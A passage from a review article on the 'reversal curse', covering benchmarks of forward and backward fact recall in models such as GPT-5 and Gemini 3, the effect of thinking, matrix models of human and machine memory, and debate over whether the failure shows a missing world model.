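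The 79% is a share of all the parents, while the 33% is a share of only the pairs that GPT-4 had already answered from the celebrity's side. GPT-4 therefore failed backward on two-thirds of the facts it could recall forward. The test left out pairs that GPT-4 could answer only from the parent's side, so it could find failures in only one direction.

Berglund and colleagues suspect that the training texts seldom put the parent first, but they could not check. Other differences between the questions could also matter. A parent may have several children, so GPT-4 could correctly name one of the celebrity's siblings instead, which is one reason for the ten tries. Parents may appear in print under more than one name or share a name with strangers, whereas "Tom Cruise" nearly always means the actor. GPT-4's later training may also have taught it to withhold information about private individuals.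 This can't fully explain the gap, because the Llama-1 models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the celebrity.

One commenter on the forum post about the paper predicted that people would show the same gap, since they remember the fact as one about the celebrity. Another predicted that people would find it easier to recall Tom Cruise from Mary Lee Pfeiffer's name than to recall her name from his, because many who would recognize her name could not produce it. The second argument is based on response availability, and it fits what psychologists have found with vocabulary.

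The celebrity test can't show whether GPT-4 was worse than people at this kind of question, because nobody seems to have published results from people. The test would be simple to run, with one group naming the parents and another naming the children, and one of the paper's authors said they would include the results if anyone ran it. The nearest comparison is Han and McClelland's chess-ranking experiment, but all five of its names were famous.

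### Famous and obscure names

There is also far more text about Tom Cruise than about his mother. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) examined the effect of this difference using the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public. The researchers counted how often names occurred in 11 terabytes of that data and chose four relations that hold in both directions: siblings, spouses, twin towns and places that share a border. They then asked the models yes-or-no questions such as "Does Diego Maradona have a sibling named Raul Maradona?" and repeated each question with the names swapped.

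The models accepted more of these facts when the common name came before the rare one. When both names were common (over 100,000 occurrences each), the order made no significant difference. Part of the gap in the celebrity test may come from starting with an obscure name rather than from the order of the names in the training text. These explanations are hard to separate because texts about famous people probably tend to name them first.

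These questions contain both names, so the model doesn't have to produce either. The result is therefore some evidence against the view that reversal failures affect only recall. But the scores count "yes" answers to true statements, so a model that answers "yes" more often when a question opens with a familiar name would get the same scores even if it had no information about the Maradona family.

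### A test of 2,150 facts

The most detailed study of deployed models is by Calderon and colleagues (February 2026). Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. Gemini 2.5 Pro selected the facts and wrote the questions, and the researchers discarded a fact if a web search found more than one possible answer to any of its questions.

One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the band Love and Money. Two questions test whether the model has stored this fact by supplying the Wikipedia article's text up to Paterson's name and having the model complete the sentence or answer a question about it. Two forward questions ask for the bassist, and two backward questions ask for the band. Each pair has one question in the article's words and one in everyday language. The last four questions are multiple-choice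 versions of these four. "Forward" means the order in the Wikipedia article, though other texts may give the same fact in the opposite order.

Each model answered every question eight times. The grade for a question is

*g* = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

which leaves out answers that are only partly right or can't be checked. A model passes a question if *g* is above 0.5. A fact counts as stored ("encoded", in the paper) if the model passes either storage question, and as known if it passes all four forward and backward questions. The table shows results for six of the thirteen models. "Thinking" means that the model writes intermediate text before it answers. The storage tests always exclude it, so that a model can't pass them by working the answer out.

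| Model | Stored | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

The best models could complete almost every fact in its original context, but without that context they often failed at least one of the four questions. One reason was the direction of the question. Without thinking, GPT-5 answered the forward questions for 82.9% of the facts it had stored and the backward questions for 74%. Every other model except Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse on backward questions. Changing the wording made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons, so the models handled rephrased questions much better than reversed ones.

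The obscurity of a fact mattered more than the direction of the question. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it could recall 84.6% of those from the most visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited, a gap of 21 points.

GPT-5's scores in each direction, combined with the share of facts it recalled in both, show how often forward and backward recall occurred together. Out of every 100 facts the model had stored, the results were roughly as follows.

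| | Backward right | Backward wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Forward right | 65 | 18 |
| Forward wrong | 9 | 8 |

GPT-5 could answer about 18 facts in 100 only forward and 9 only backward, so about 27 in 100 were one-way, three times the nine-point gap. Perhaps other texts gave the backward-only facts in the opposite order from Wikipedia, or the backward questions happened to have easier answers.

Yule's Q for this table is about .5, compared with about .9 for Kahana's students when the direction changed between tests. The comparison is only suggestive, because Kahana's baseline was the agreement between two tests in the same direction, and there is no such figure for GPT-5.

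A backward score of 74% is also far above the near-zero scores of models fine-tuned on invented facts. But the web contains many of these real facts in both orders, and a model trained on both can answer the backward question without reversing anything. The higher score therefore doesn't show that newer models have learned to reverse facts.

Some backward questions also include extra clues. Several films may have premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so a question whose answer is *There's Still Tomorrow* has to include the director's name, Paola Cortellesi. A model could then get the title from her name alone. The gap might be larger if every backward question depended only on the fact being tested.

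### Does multiple choice reveal a backward connection?

On the multiple-choice versions, nine of the thirteen models did better on backward questions than on forward ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues reason that a model without a connection from Paterson to the band should do badly in any format. They conclude that the reversal curse is "a recall phenomenon rather than a lack of bidirectional association".

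The first half of this conclusion is well supported. When GPT-5 can complete the sentence about Paterson but can't name the band, it has stored the fact but doesn't recall it when asked the backward question. The second half is doubtful, because a model can pass both the storage test and the multiple-choice test without a backward connection.

Calderon and colleagues left out backward storage questions because the surrounding text often contains the answer, which is frequently the page title. They acknowledge that using only forward storage questions could bias the comparison. They found the same pattern when they included facts the models had not stored, and again when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places. These checks make the gap more credible, but they don't show how the models store the facts.

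The multiple-choice question about Paterson offers four bands: Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. A model can eliminate Friends Again because the question identifies it as the founders' former band. For each remaining band, the model can recall forward from the band to its bassist and check whether the bassist is Paterson. Lin and colleagues' fine-tuned models could have used the same shortcut.

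The wrong options may also explain why the backward versions were often easier. The instructions for writing them suggested using other names from the article. For the forward question about the bassist, two of the three wrong options are James Grant and Stuart Kerr, founding members of the same band. Telling a band's bassist from its drummer takes more exact knowledge than telling one band from another.

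More direct evidence suggests the opposite, though it comes from much smaller models. Coda-Forno and colleagues examined models that had learned to answer in both directions and found signs that the models stored the two directions as separate entries.

A fairer test of the deployed models would compare the probability of the right band with that of a random one, given only the question about Paterson, as Berglund and colleagues did with GPT-3. The companies behind most leading models don't reveal these probabilities, but anyone can download the Gemma 3 models and measure them. If a model failed to name the right band but still gave it a higher probability than a random one, the model would have some backward connection. For facts that appear online in both orders, this result wouldn't show that the model had formed the connection by reversing a forward sentence.

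### Thinking before answering

Thinking almost closes the gap in the strongest models. With thinking, GPT-5's score rose by 12 points on forward questions and 19 on backward ones, which reduced the gap from about nine points to two. The Gemma 3 models, which weren't specially trained to think, didn't show this benefit. When the researchers prompted them to think step by step, the larger ones were more likely to give at least one correct answer in eight tries but less likely to be right consistently.

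A question about who formed a band doesn't have several steps, so it isn't obvious why thinking should help. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking might make the answers more varied, so that one is occasionally right, let the model infer the answer from other facts, or help it reach a fact it has stored. They reject the first for models trained to think, because thinking made those models' answers more consistent. They favour the third because thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that these models had stored but didn't know, and no more than about 20% of those they hadn't stored.

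For backward questions, however, a model could also think of likely answers and test each one forward. A user on the forum reported in 2023 that this worked with GPT-4. When asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son and told to list celebrities and their mothers if it didn't know, it usually found Tom Cruise. People do something similar when they recite the months from January to find the one before August. This method works only if the model has stored the forward fact, which would also explain why thinking helps so little when it hasn't. A correct answer after thinking is therefore weak evidence that the model has a direct connection from the cue to the target.

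*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at what thinking contributes. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on two sets of 1,000 factual questions, most of which needed only one step to answer. Each model could answer with thinking switched on or off, so its stored knowledge was the same in both conditions. Gekhman also worked on WikiProfile, so the two studies are not fully independent.

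Gekhman and colleagues sampled up to 100 answers per question and checked whether at least one was right. Thinking still helped, and its advantage often grew with more tries. On one question set, it nearly doubled the share of questions for which Qwen3-32B gave a correct answer. If thinking only made likely answers more likely, its advantage should have shrunk, because the model would eventually have given those answers without thinking. Questions labelled as complex didn't benefit more than simple ones, so breaking a problem into steps can't be the main reason thinking helps.

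Part of the benefit came from extra computation, regardless of the text's content. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The table shows how often a single answer was right.

| Text before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| The model's own thinking | 27.9% | 56.9% |

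Repeating "Let me think." many times helped more than including it once, which suggests that the model used the extra tokens to keep searching internally. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, more repetition stopped helping or made the results worse. Over many tries, the model reached correct answers with its own thinking that it did not reach with any amount of filler.

The rest of the benefit came from related facts. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name with thinking off, but with thinking on it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then turned thinking off and added the facts from that list to the prompt, except for the statement that gave the answer. The model again named Birendra, but it named the seventh king when the prompt contained filler of the same length instead. The researchers call this factual priming and compare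 it to the way one idea makes related ideas easier for people to recall.

Recalling facts this way is risky because the model may invent some of them. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of the final answers were right when every fact in the thinking was correct, but only 32.2% were right when at least one was false. Much of that difference arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers. When Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, attempts with false facts were still less accurate, but the difference was much smaller. The comparison doesn't prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers.

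Gekhman and colleagues did not analyse backward questions separately, so it is uncertain which of these effects closes the gap on WikiProfile. They observed that the models often listed candidate answers while thinking, as they would in a forward search. Testing the models on WikiProfile's backward questions with filler in place of thinking would help settle which effect is responsible. If filler closed the gap as well as real thinking did, the models would not need to write down candidates to find the answer.

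### Newly learned facts and newer models

Thinking is less effective when a model has learned a fact in only one order. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) trained models to think before answering questions about Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities. With ordinary fine-tuning, the models failed the backward questions even after several attempts. Thinking produced some correct answers, but the models did best when the original statements were in their context. The paper concludes that strict reversal of facts held in the weights "remains a persistent challenge".

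The comparison with WikiProfile involves different models and training, but the facts also differ. The training texts about the invented celebrities contained no intermediate facts that could lead from the description back to the name. Real facts come with many related ones, such as a band's albums, its other members and its home city, and some texts state them in the opposite order. GPT-5's small remaining gap is therefore weak evidence of how a model would handle a fact it had read once, in one direction, in an obscure document.

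Models may also be able to get better at this kind of thinking. Ma and Hewitt's *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that four reasoning models recalled facts better when the prompt told them to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics or coding. It also showed that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, can teach it to search its memory more effectively.

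The newest models Calderon and colleagues tested were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Much stronger models have come out since, but there seem to be no published results on how well they answer backward questions, with or without thinking.

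## Mathematical models of one-way and two-way memory

Psychologists and machine-learning researchers have modelled a learned pair as a matrix that turns a cue into a target. They fill in the matrix in much the same way, so the same simple algebra can show what makes a memory work in one direction only, in both directions through separate links, or in both through a single link.

### Storing a pair as a matrix

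The distributed memory models that Kahana analyses represent each item as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Suppose item A is a = (1, 0) and item B is b = (0, 1). The models use much longer vectors, but two numbers are enough to show how storage works.

The memory is a matrix, W, here with two rows and two columns. To store the pair, the model adds the outer product ba′ to W, which multiplies every element of b by every element of a. The first row is b's first element times a, or (0, 0), and the second row is b's second element times a, or (1, 0). To recall, the model multiplies each row by the cue, element by element, and adds up the products. When the cue is a, the first row gives 0 and the second gives 1, so Wa = (0, 1), which is b. When the cue is b, both rows give 0, so Wb = (0, 0), which contains no trace of a.

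This happens because multiplying ba′ by any cue gives b times the cue's similarity to a, measured by their dot product (the sum of the products of matching elements). The vector a acts only as an address, and b only as the content at that address. Backward recall needs another term, ab′, in which they swap roles.

| What the model stores | Rows of W | Result of cue a | Result of cue b |
|---|---|---|---|
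| ba′ | (0, 0) and (1, 0) | b | nothing |
| ba′ + ab′ | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | b | a |
| (a + b)(a + b)′ | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | a + b | a + b |

In the last row, the model adds the two vectors, then stores the outer product of the sum with itself, which is called autoassociation. This product expands to aa′ + ba′ + ab′ + bb′, so it contains the forward term, the backward term and a link from each item to itself. Either item brings back the whole pair, as the Gestalt psychologists proposed. This store can't favour one direction, because if the learner gives a the weight *p* and b the weight *q*, the forward and backward terms both get the weight *pq*. In the store with two separate terms, one can be stronger than the other.

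The model stores every pair in a list by adding its outer product to the same matrix, so similar cues interfere. If a second pair's cue has a similarity of .6 to cue a, then a retrieves its own partner at full strength plus the second pair's target at .6 strength.

### Two weights and their correlation

Kahana's general rule gives the forward and backward terms separate weights:

W(new) = W(old) + γ_f ba′ + γ_b ab′

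The weights γ_f and γ_b vary from pair to pair, for example because the learner pays more attention to some pairs than to others. Their averages determine which direction is easier. Their correlation across pairs determines whether success in one direction predicts success in the other. If the forward and backward associations are independent, their weights are uncorrelated, and the forward weight is traditionally assumed to be higher on average. Associative symmetry requires the two weights to be equal in every pair, which makes them perfectly correlated.

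Kahana then derives the correlation between the quality of the information retrieved by forward and backward cues. For long vectors, this is almost the same as the correlation between the forward and backward weights. Independent associations therefore predict a correlation of 0, and associative symmetry predicts 1. Both predict 1 for two tests in the same direction, because those tests use the same weight. People's results for word pairs were close to the symmetric prediction.

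When vectors have few elements, even independent links produce some correlation, because chance differences in the vectors' magnitudes affect recall in both directions. For twelve pairs and weights with a variance of .25, Kahana's formula gives a correlation of about .14 for vectors of 100 elements and .02 for vectors of 1,000.

In this notation, a language model with the strict form of the reversal curse has γ_b = 0 for every fact. This is an extreme case of independent associations, and the data on word pairs rule it out for human memory.

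A symmetric store can still produce asymmetric recall. Suppose that a already has *J* other associates and b has *K*, all stored by autoassociation with equal strength. Then

Wa = (*J* + 1)a + b + the *J* associates of a

Wb = (*K* + 1)b + a + the *K* associates of b

When *J* is 5 and *K* is 2, as in the example of "slender" and "command", backward recall will be easier. The shift in the meaning of "bank" after "river" can make forward recall easier instead. If the stored version of "bank" has a similarity of .6 to the ordinary word, "river" will retrieve the pair at full strength and "bank" will retrieve it at .6 of that strength.

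A symmetric store hidden by competition of this kind is unlikely to fully explain reversal failures in language models. However many competitors there are, a symmetric store returns the target with some strength and an unrelated item with none, so the right name should still be more probable than a random one. Berglund and colleagues looked for that difference in GPT-3 and did not find it.

### Context and the forward bias in lists

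None of these stores explains why people recalling a list tend to move forward through it. In an earlier model, Howard and Kahana simply gave forward associations more weight. Their temporal context model instead derives the bias from how a person's mental context changes during study.

Context here is a vector, t, that represents the mental background against which a word appears. Every word brings back some context from earlier experience, which then mixes with the current context:

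t(now) = ρ t(before) + β t(retrieved by the word)

The number β determines how much the word changes the context, and the model adjusts ρ to keep the vector's length at 1. Two matrices of outer products store the associations, one from contexts to words and one from words to contexts, with no direct links between words. A recalled word retrieves context, which cues each other word more strongly the better it matches the context in which the person studied that word.

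Suppose the list is "absence, hollow, pupil", β is .6, ρ is .8, and the words' earlier contexts are unrelated. Recalling "hollow" brings back two kinds of context.

| Context that returns with "hollow" | Match with "absence" | Match with "pupil" |
|---|---|---|
| From before the list | 0 | .48 |
| From the list itself | .80 | .80 |
| Both, with equal weight | .80 | 1.28 |

The earlier context of "hollow" entered the mixture only when "hollow" appeared. It was therefore still present when the person studied "pupil", but it had not been there for "absence". The list context changes gradually, so it matches both neighbours equally well. The sum favours the next word without making the previous one unreachable. (The example leaves out the context already present at the moment of recall, and the rule that converts matches into probabilities.)

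The balance between the two kinds of context is adjustable. If the model retrieved only the earlier context, it would recall forward and never backward, and if it retrieved only the list context, it would be equally likely to recall in either direction. Howard and Kahana gave the two equal weight in their simulations.

The same equations, applied unchanged to a pair, would also favour the second word. People's recall of pairs is symmetric, so explaining it seems to require a further assumption, such as that people store the two words as a unit.

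### Attention heads that resemble the context model

*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared a successor of this model, contextual maintenance and retrieval, with attention heads in language models. Most language models are transformers, in which attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head computes a query from the current token, and a key and a value from each earlier token. The better a key matches the query, the more of that token's value the head passes on.

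An outer-product memory works in almost the same way. When it stores ba′, b is the value and a is the key, and multiplying the stored matrix by a cue returns b scaled by how well a matches the cue. Ji-An and colleagues show that both matrices in the human model can be rewritten exactly as a simplified attention head (linear attention). Standard attention adds a step that gives the best matches more weight.

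They were mainly interested in induction heads. When a token appears for the second time, an induction head attends to whatever followed it the first time and makes that token more probable. After "light, cat, table, water, light, cat", it raises the probability of "table". In one version of the circuit, a first head finds the earlier "cat" and retrieves its position, and a second head uses that position to find the next word. Similarly, in the model of human memory, the word retrieves its old context, and the context retrieves a word.

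To measure the resemblance, Ji-An and colleagues gave models a random sequence of tokens twice and recorded how strongly each head attended to tokens at different distances from the current token's earlier occurrence. In GPT-2, several induction heads attended most to tokens near that occurrence, especially those after it. Across twelve models, the human memory model fitted the strongest induction heads better than a bell curve with the same number of adjustable parameters. The average error for the top twenty heads was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for the bell curve. The fitted values of β were also in the range found for people.

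Removing the 10% of heads that most resembled the human model usually impaired language models' use of long contexts more than removing the same number at random. This shows that these heads matter, but not that their human-like pattern makes them useful. Other heads can also compensate for missing ones, which makes such experiments harder to interpret.

The output of whole models looks less human. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, gave models with 7 to 9 billion parameters a list of 500 common words in random order, followed by a repeat of a word from the middle. They averaged the models' next-word probabilities over 5,000 shuffled lists. In five of the eight models, probability peaked sharply at the word that had followed the repeated word in the list. The word before the repeated word was no more probable than distant words, whereas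 in people the probability falls off gradually on both sides.

Induction heads seem to produce much of the peak. When Bajaj and colleagues removed induction heads from one version of Mistral, the next word's probability fell from 4.3% with one head removed to 1.4% with 100 removed. Removing random heads usually raised the probability. Llama 3.1 8B showed hardly any preference for the next word, although Ji-An and colleagues had found heads that resembled the human model in the closely related Llama 3 8B. Some heads can therefore have a human-like pattern that doesn't appear in the model's output.

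The models were also continuing a text rather than recalling a list in any order, so the tasks are not equivalent. More importantly, these experiments concern text in the context, whereas the reversal curse concerns facts stored in the weights.

### What next-token training adds to the weights

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the most direct mathematical account of the failure. It analyses gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to reduce its prediction error. This work is separate from the 2026 experiments with invented families by Zhu, Liu and colleagues.

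Their simplest model predicts one token from one other token. It has a matrix of scores, one for every possible cue and answer, and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose that training shows it a followed by b. Written in the same order as Kahana's equations, each step of gradient descent changes the matrix by

η(b − p)a′

where η is the size of the step and p is the list of probabilities that the model currently gives to each possible answer. This is again an outer product, with a as the address. The difference from Kahana's rule is that the model stores only the part of b that it failed to predict, so the changes shrink as it learns.

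If a and b are the only tokens and the model starts with no knowledge, p is (.5, .5). With η at 1, the first step produces a matrix with the rows (−.5, 0) and (.5, 0). Given a, the scores for a and b are now −.5 and .5, which raises the probability of b from 50% to 73%. Given b, the model uses the second column, which still contains only zeros, so the probability of a stays at 50%. More training on the same sequence moves the probability of b given a towards 100% but never changes the second column. Jeon and colleagues prove the same result for two-token sequences and a vocabulary of any size.

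The 2024 proof also covers a harder case, in which the model learns many other pairs in both orders and could in principle pick up a general rule, but doesn't. Each token has a long random vector, and such vectors are almost completely dissimilar, so learning one pair has almost no effect on another. However well the model learns its training data, the probability of the missing reverse answer can remain below twice that of a random guess. Starting from pretrained weights doesn't help if the new pairs begin near chance.

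Zhu and colleagues then prove a similar result for a one-layer transformer trained on three-token sentences, each consisting of an entity, a relation and another entity. The probability of the correct answer approaches 1 in the forward direction, while in the reverse direction, if it is missing from the training data, it never exceeds that of a random guess.

This proof assumes that every entity is a single token and that the relevant weights start at zero. A more restrictive assumption is that the last token of the prompt can't attend to itself. In a three-token sentence, that token is the relation, so the prediction depends only on the first entity. A model that can't use the relation can't learn that "is the child of" reverses "is the parent of", so the theorem provides little evidence about whether a more capable model could learn the rule.

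Their experiment with a 24-layer transformer, which had no such restriction, is better evidence on that point. The model trained on 140 pairs in both orders and another 60 in only one order. Over ten runs, it did no better than guessing when tested on those 60 in the reverse order, and the corresponding scores inside the model stayed close to zero. But the vocabulary had only 800 tokens, and the proofs do not extend to models with many layers.

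The same algebra helps explain why writing out intermediate steps is useful. Suppose a model has learned that A leads to B and that B leads to C, so the matrix contains ba′ + cb′. The cue a retrieves b but not c. If the model writes down b and uses it as a new cue, it retrieves c. Zhu and colleagues prove a version of this for their one-layer transformer. But forward steps from b never lead back to a, so the model has to test candidates to answer a backward question.

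### How masked training supplies the backward term

Masked diffusion models learn by filling in blanks. When training hides A in "A is B", B becomes the cue and A the target, so the same learning rule adds a term of the form ab′. Jeon and colleagues set out to explain why what the model learns this way carries over to a backward question, where B comes before the blank instead of after it.

In a one-layer model, B's contribution to the score for A is the product of two numbers, α × Y. Y reflects what the model has stored, and measures how strongly B supports A as an answer, wherever the two appear. The attention weight α reflects how the model retrieves it, and measures how much the blank draws on B, which depends on their positions. Reversing the order of A and B changes α but not Y.

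In the analysis, training with A hidden raises Y for A and lowers it for every other answer to B. A small enough such step also reduces the error on the reversed question, as long as the blank attends at least somewhat to B in both orders. A blank that attends strongly to B in one order should tend to do so in the other.

The last part depends on how the model represents position. LLaDA and Dream use RoPE, which rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. For RoPE, the proof assumes that the keys vary at least as much along the direction of the query as across it. Jeon and colleagues call this a statistical idealization and do not claim that trained models satisfy it. Under that assumption, the expected correlation between the attention scores in the two orders is at least .337 when B is the same distance from the blank in both, up to 50 tokens away. ALiBi, which only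 adjusts attention according to distance, gives a correlation of exactly 1 without the assumption.

An older method adds the position directly to each token's vector, which also ties Y to a position. It should therefore have the lowest backward accuracy, and on ten-token sequences it did, at 11.5%. RoPE scored much higher, and ALiBi scored highest.

The proofs cover one layer and mostly the immediate effect of one small training step. They show the direction in which the backward probability should move but not the level it will reach. In a real sentence, other words also compete for attention from the blank. The proofs also assume that the model has already learned the inverse relation. Still, when Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA on facts in forward order only, the probability of the correct backward answer rose steadily, as the theory predicts.

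Training sometimes hides A and sometimes hides B, so it adds both ab′ and ba′. The result resembles the store with two separate terms rather than autoassociation. This is consistent with Coda-Forno and colleagues, who found signs of separate entries in models that had learned to answer both ways.

### The identity bridge

An autoregressive model might also acquire the backward term without seeing any fact in reverse. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* adds seemingly uninformative statements, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These correspond to the links from each item to itself, aa′ and bb′. Together with the forward fact, ba′, they supply three of the four terms of an autoassociative store.

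The fourth term can come from a preference for simple solutions. Among the matrices that fit the training data, gradient descent can favour one with a small nuclear norm, which roughly means one built from few outer products. For a matrix with two rows and two columns, the square of this norm is the sum of the squared entries plus twice the absolute value of the determinant. Suppose that training fixes three entries at 1 and leaves the backward entry, *x*, free. The rows are then (1, *x*) and (1, 1), and the squared norm is

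3 + *x*² + 2|1 − *x*|

This is 5 when *x* is 0 and falls to its minimum, 4, when *x* is 1. The simplest matrix therefore has all four entries equal to 1, which is (a + b)(a + b)′. Without the identity statements, the rows would be (0, *x*) and (1, 0), the squared norm would be (1 + |*x*|)², and the simplest choice for *x* would be 0.

The preference arises because the model's matrix is the product of two matrices, which gradient descent adjusts separately. The 2024 proof treats the product as one matrix, and in that case gradient descent favours a small sum of squares. In this example the sum is 3 + *x*², which is lowest when *x* is 0. The two proofs therefore do not contradict each other.

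The actual theorem constrains differences between scores, not individual entries, so it guarantees only that the right backward answer scores higher than the others. It also assumes that the model's attention always weights the entity and the relation equally, and that each entity is a single token with its own unrelated vector. Its most important assumption is that the vector for "wife of" is the exact negative of the one for "husband of". This lets the relation select the right member of the pair, since an autoassociative store returns both. The justification is that pretraining tends to place opposite relations in roughly opposite directions.

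An experiment tested the recipe in a real model by fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B (2024), which has about a billion parameters, on 100 randomly matched pairs of names. When trained on forward facts alone, the model correctly answered almost no backward questions about husbands and wives or parents and children. With the added statements, it correctly answered nearly 50%. The statements also gave it practice at producing the first name of each pair, which improves response availability, but picking at random from the 100 available names would succeed only 1% of the time.

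The wording mattered. "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" worked, but "The name of Alice is Alice" did not help at all, although the theory treats the two as equivalent. Even with six copies of each forward fact in training, the model sometimes learned to copy the name in the question, answering that the wife of Bob is Bob.

Accuracy also fell as the names got longer, from close to 100% when the "names" were one-token numbers to about 50% for two-token names and 10% for three-token names. It varied with weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training and encourages a small nuclear norm. Accuracy rose from 12% to 55% as the setting increased from 0.15 to 0.30, then fell to 33% at 0.45. The rise fits the proposed explanation, but the narrow range of effective settings and the low accuracy on longer names suggest that the recipe is far from a general remedy.

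### Is the likeness structural or only formal?

The likeness is formal if the same equations happen to describe both systems, and structural if corresponding parts do corresponding jobs. The shared outer product is weak evidence of structural likeness, because almost any simple system that learns to produce one vector from another can be written with one.

For facts in the weights, the likeness between language models and people seems to be only formal, and the algebra is most useful for showing where they differ. Next-token training adds ba′ and leaves out ab′, whereas people who study a word pair behave as if they had stored both, with weights that rise and fall together. Zhu and colleagues could derive the missing term from the training procedure and then look for it inside a trained model, while Kahana inferred the human terms from patterns of right and wrong answers, which several kinds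 of memory store could produce.

Attention heads are closer in structure to the human model, because both retrieve an earlier position or context in one step and use it to find a word in a second. But the human model updates its context one word at a time, while a transformer represents positions directly and can process a whole text at once. Ji-An and colleagues leave open whether larger transformers work the way the human model describes. Even if they do, the similarity would be to people's memory for a recent list, and it would not explain why a model can't name the first woman in space from her description.

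## Whether the failure shows a missing world model

Next-token training can leave a model with a memory that works in only one direction. Some readers of the 2023 experiments drew a larger conclusion, that such a model has no unified world model that it can use from any side. Nobody seems to have written the argument out in full, but it needs roughly these premises and conclusions:

1. A model trained on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" can describe her when given her name, but the description makes her name no more probable than a random one.
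2. A system that represented Barrington and the director as one person could get from either to the other.
3. The model therefore has no such representation of this fact.
4. The model learned everything else it knows in the same way.
5. The model therefore has no unified representation of the world.

Berglund and colleagues supplied the evidence for the first premise. They call the result "a basic failure of logical deduction", though they grant that this is a simplification, and they don't claim that models lack a world model. Some readers drew stronger conclusions. The Language Log post about their paper called the result one of the clearest arguments for neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logical rules. A commenter on the forum where Berglund and colleagues presented the paper argued that the result counts against the idea that language models simply simulate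 people, because a simulated person who knew that A is B could easily answer the reversed question. The commenter asked what form a model's world model takes, if it has one.

Another commenter noted that the argument also depends on a comparison with people. People learn reversed relations, so a network that learned as well as people do, and in a similar way, should learn them too. The commenter accepted this "barring much stronger evidence about humans failing to reverse", and that evidence hasn't appeared. People recall arbitrary word pairs about equally well in both directions, and those who learned Han and McClelland's chess statements well could reverse them. But this shows only that people do better than the models, and they could do so with either one record of each fact or two.

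### Is logic the right standard?

The forum essay with the subtitle "still aren't antropomorphising enough" attributes the failure to salience rather than a missing world model. It argues that some concepts come to mind more easily than others, and that the same effect should appear in any network of concepts, whether in a brain or a computer. Salience may explain part of the celebrity test results but not the fine-tuning results. In the fine-tuning experiments, GPT-3 failed to produce whichever item had come first in training, whether that was the name or the description, so the cause can't simply be that names are less salient than descriptions.

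A different objection is that logic is the wrong standard. Berglund and colleagues reason that if A is B, then B is A, because identity is symmetric. A forum commenter replied that "is" rarely expresses identity. The commenter's last ten tweets containing the phrase "A is B" used "is" in ten different senses, most of which can't be reversed. For example, a white horse is a horse, but a horse is not always a white horse. A model that stored both orders identically would therefore make mistakes.

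The commenter also argues that the ideal itself may be at fault by considering how often people ask a question. If they ask it often, its answer will appear in the training texts, and the model can learn it directly. If they rarely ask it, the failure can't matter much.

The point about "is" is correct, but it doesn't invalidate the experiments, because "the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'" describes only one person and the reversed question therefore has one answer. Jeon and colleagues define success more carefully, as recovering A from B under the appropriate inverse relation, and warn that swapping A and B may test for "over-reversal" instead. A commenter on Language Log similarly noted that a model that always inferred "B is A" would be reasoning just as badly.

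Caution about reversing sentences that may not be reversible can't explain the failure either. As another forum reply noted, "A mothered B" doesn't imply that B mothered A, but it does make it likely that B knows A. Even a cautious learner should therefore find A somewhat more probable after reading about B, but GPT-3 showed no such increase.

The dilemma is harder to answer, but it concerns a different question. Someone who raises it accepts that the model can't reverse the fact and argues that no one should care. But rare questions that don't matter individually may matter collectively.

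### One record or two?

A model that answers in both directions might have one record of the fact or two separate ones, and its answers alone won't show which. To find out, Coda-Forno and colleagues looked inside models they had trained to reverse facts by hiding words. They recorded the pattern of activity in each layer just before the model supplied the missing item, for both the forward and backward questions, and measured the angle between the two patterns. If both questions used a single record, these patterns should have been closer to each other than to the patterns for unrelated facts.

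Averaged over twenty facts, the forward and backward patterns stayed far apart. In the models trained like BERT, Coda-Forno and colleagues could also measure how close two patterns for the same fact can be, by comparing the pattern when the answer was hidden with the pattern when it was visible.

Two patterns can be far apart and still have a regular connection, such as a fixed step from any fact to its reverse. To look for one, Coda-Forno and colleagues subtracted each fact's backward pattern from its forward pattern, then trained a simple classifier to distinguish these differences from the differences between separate facts. In the adapted autoregressive models, the classifier could not distinguish reversals from differences between unrelated facts. In the BERT-like models, it mainly confused reversals with differences between facts about the same first item. Coda-Forno and colleagues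 conclude that both kinds of model probably store the two directions as distinct entries.

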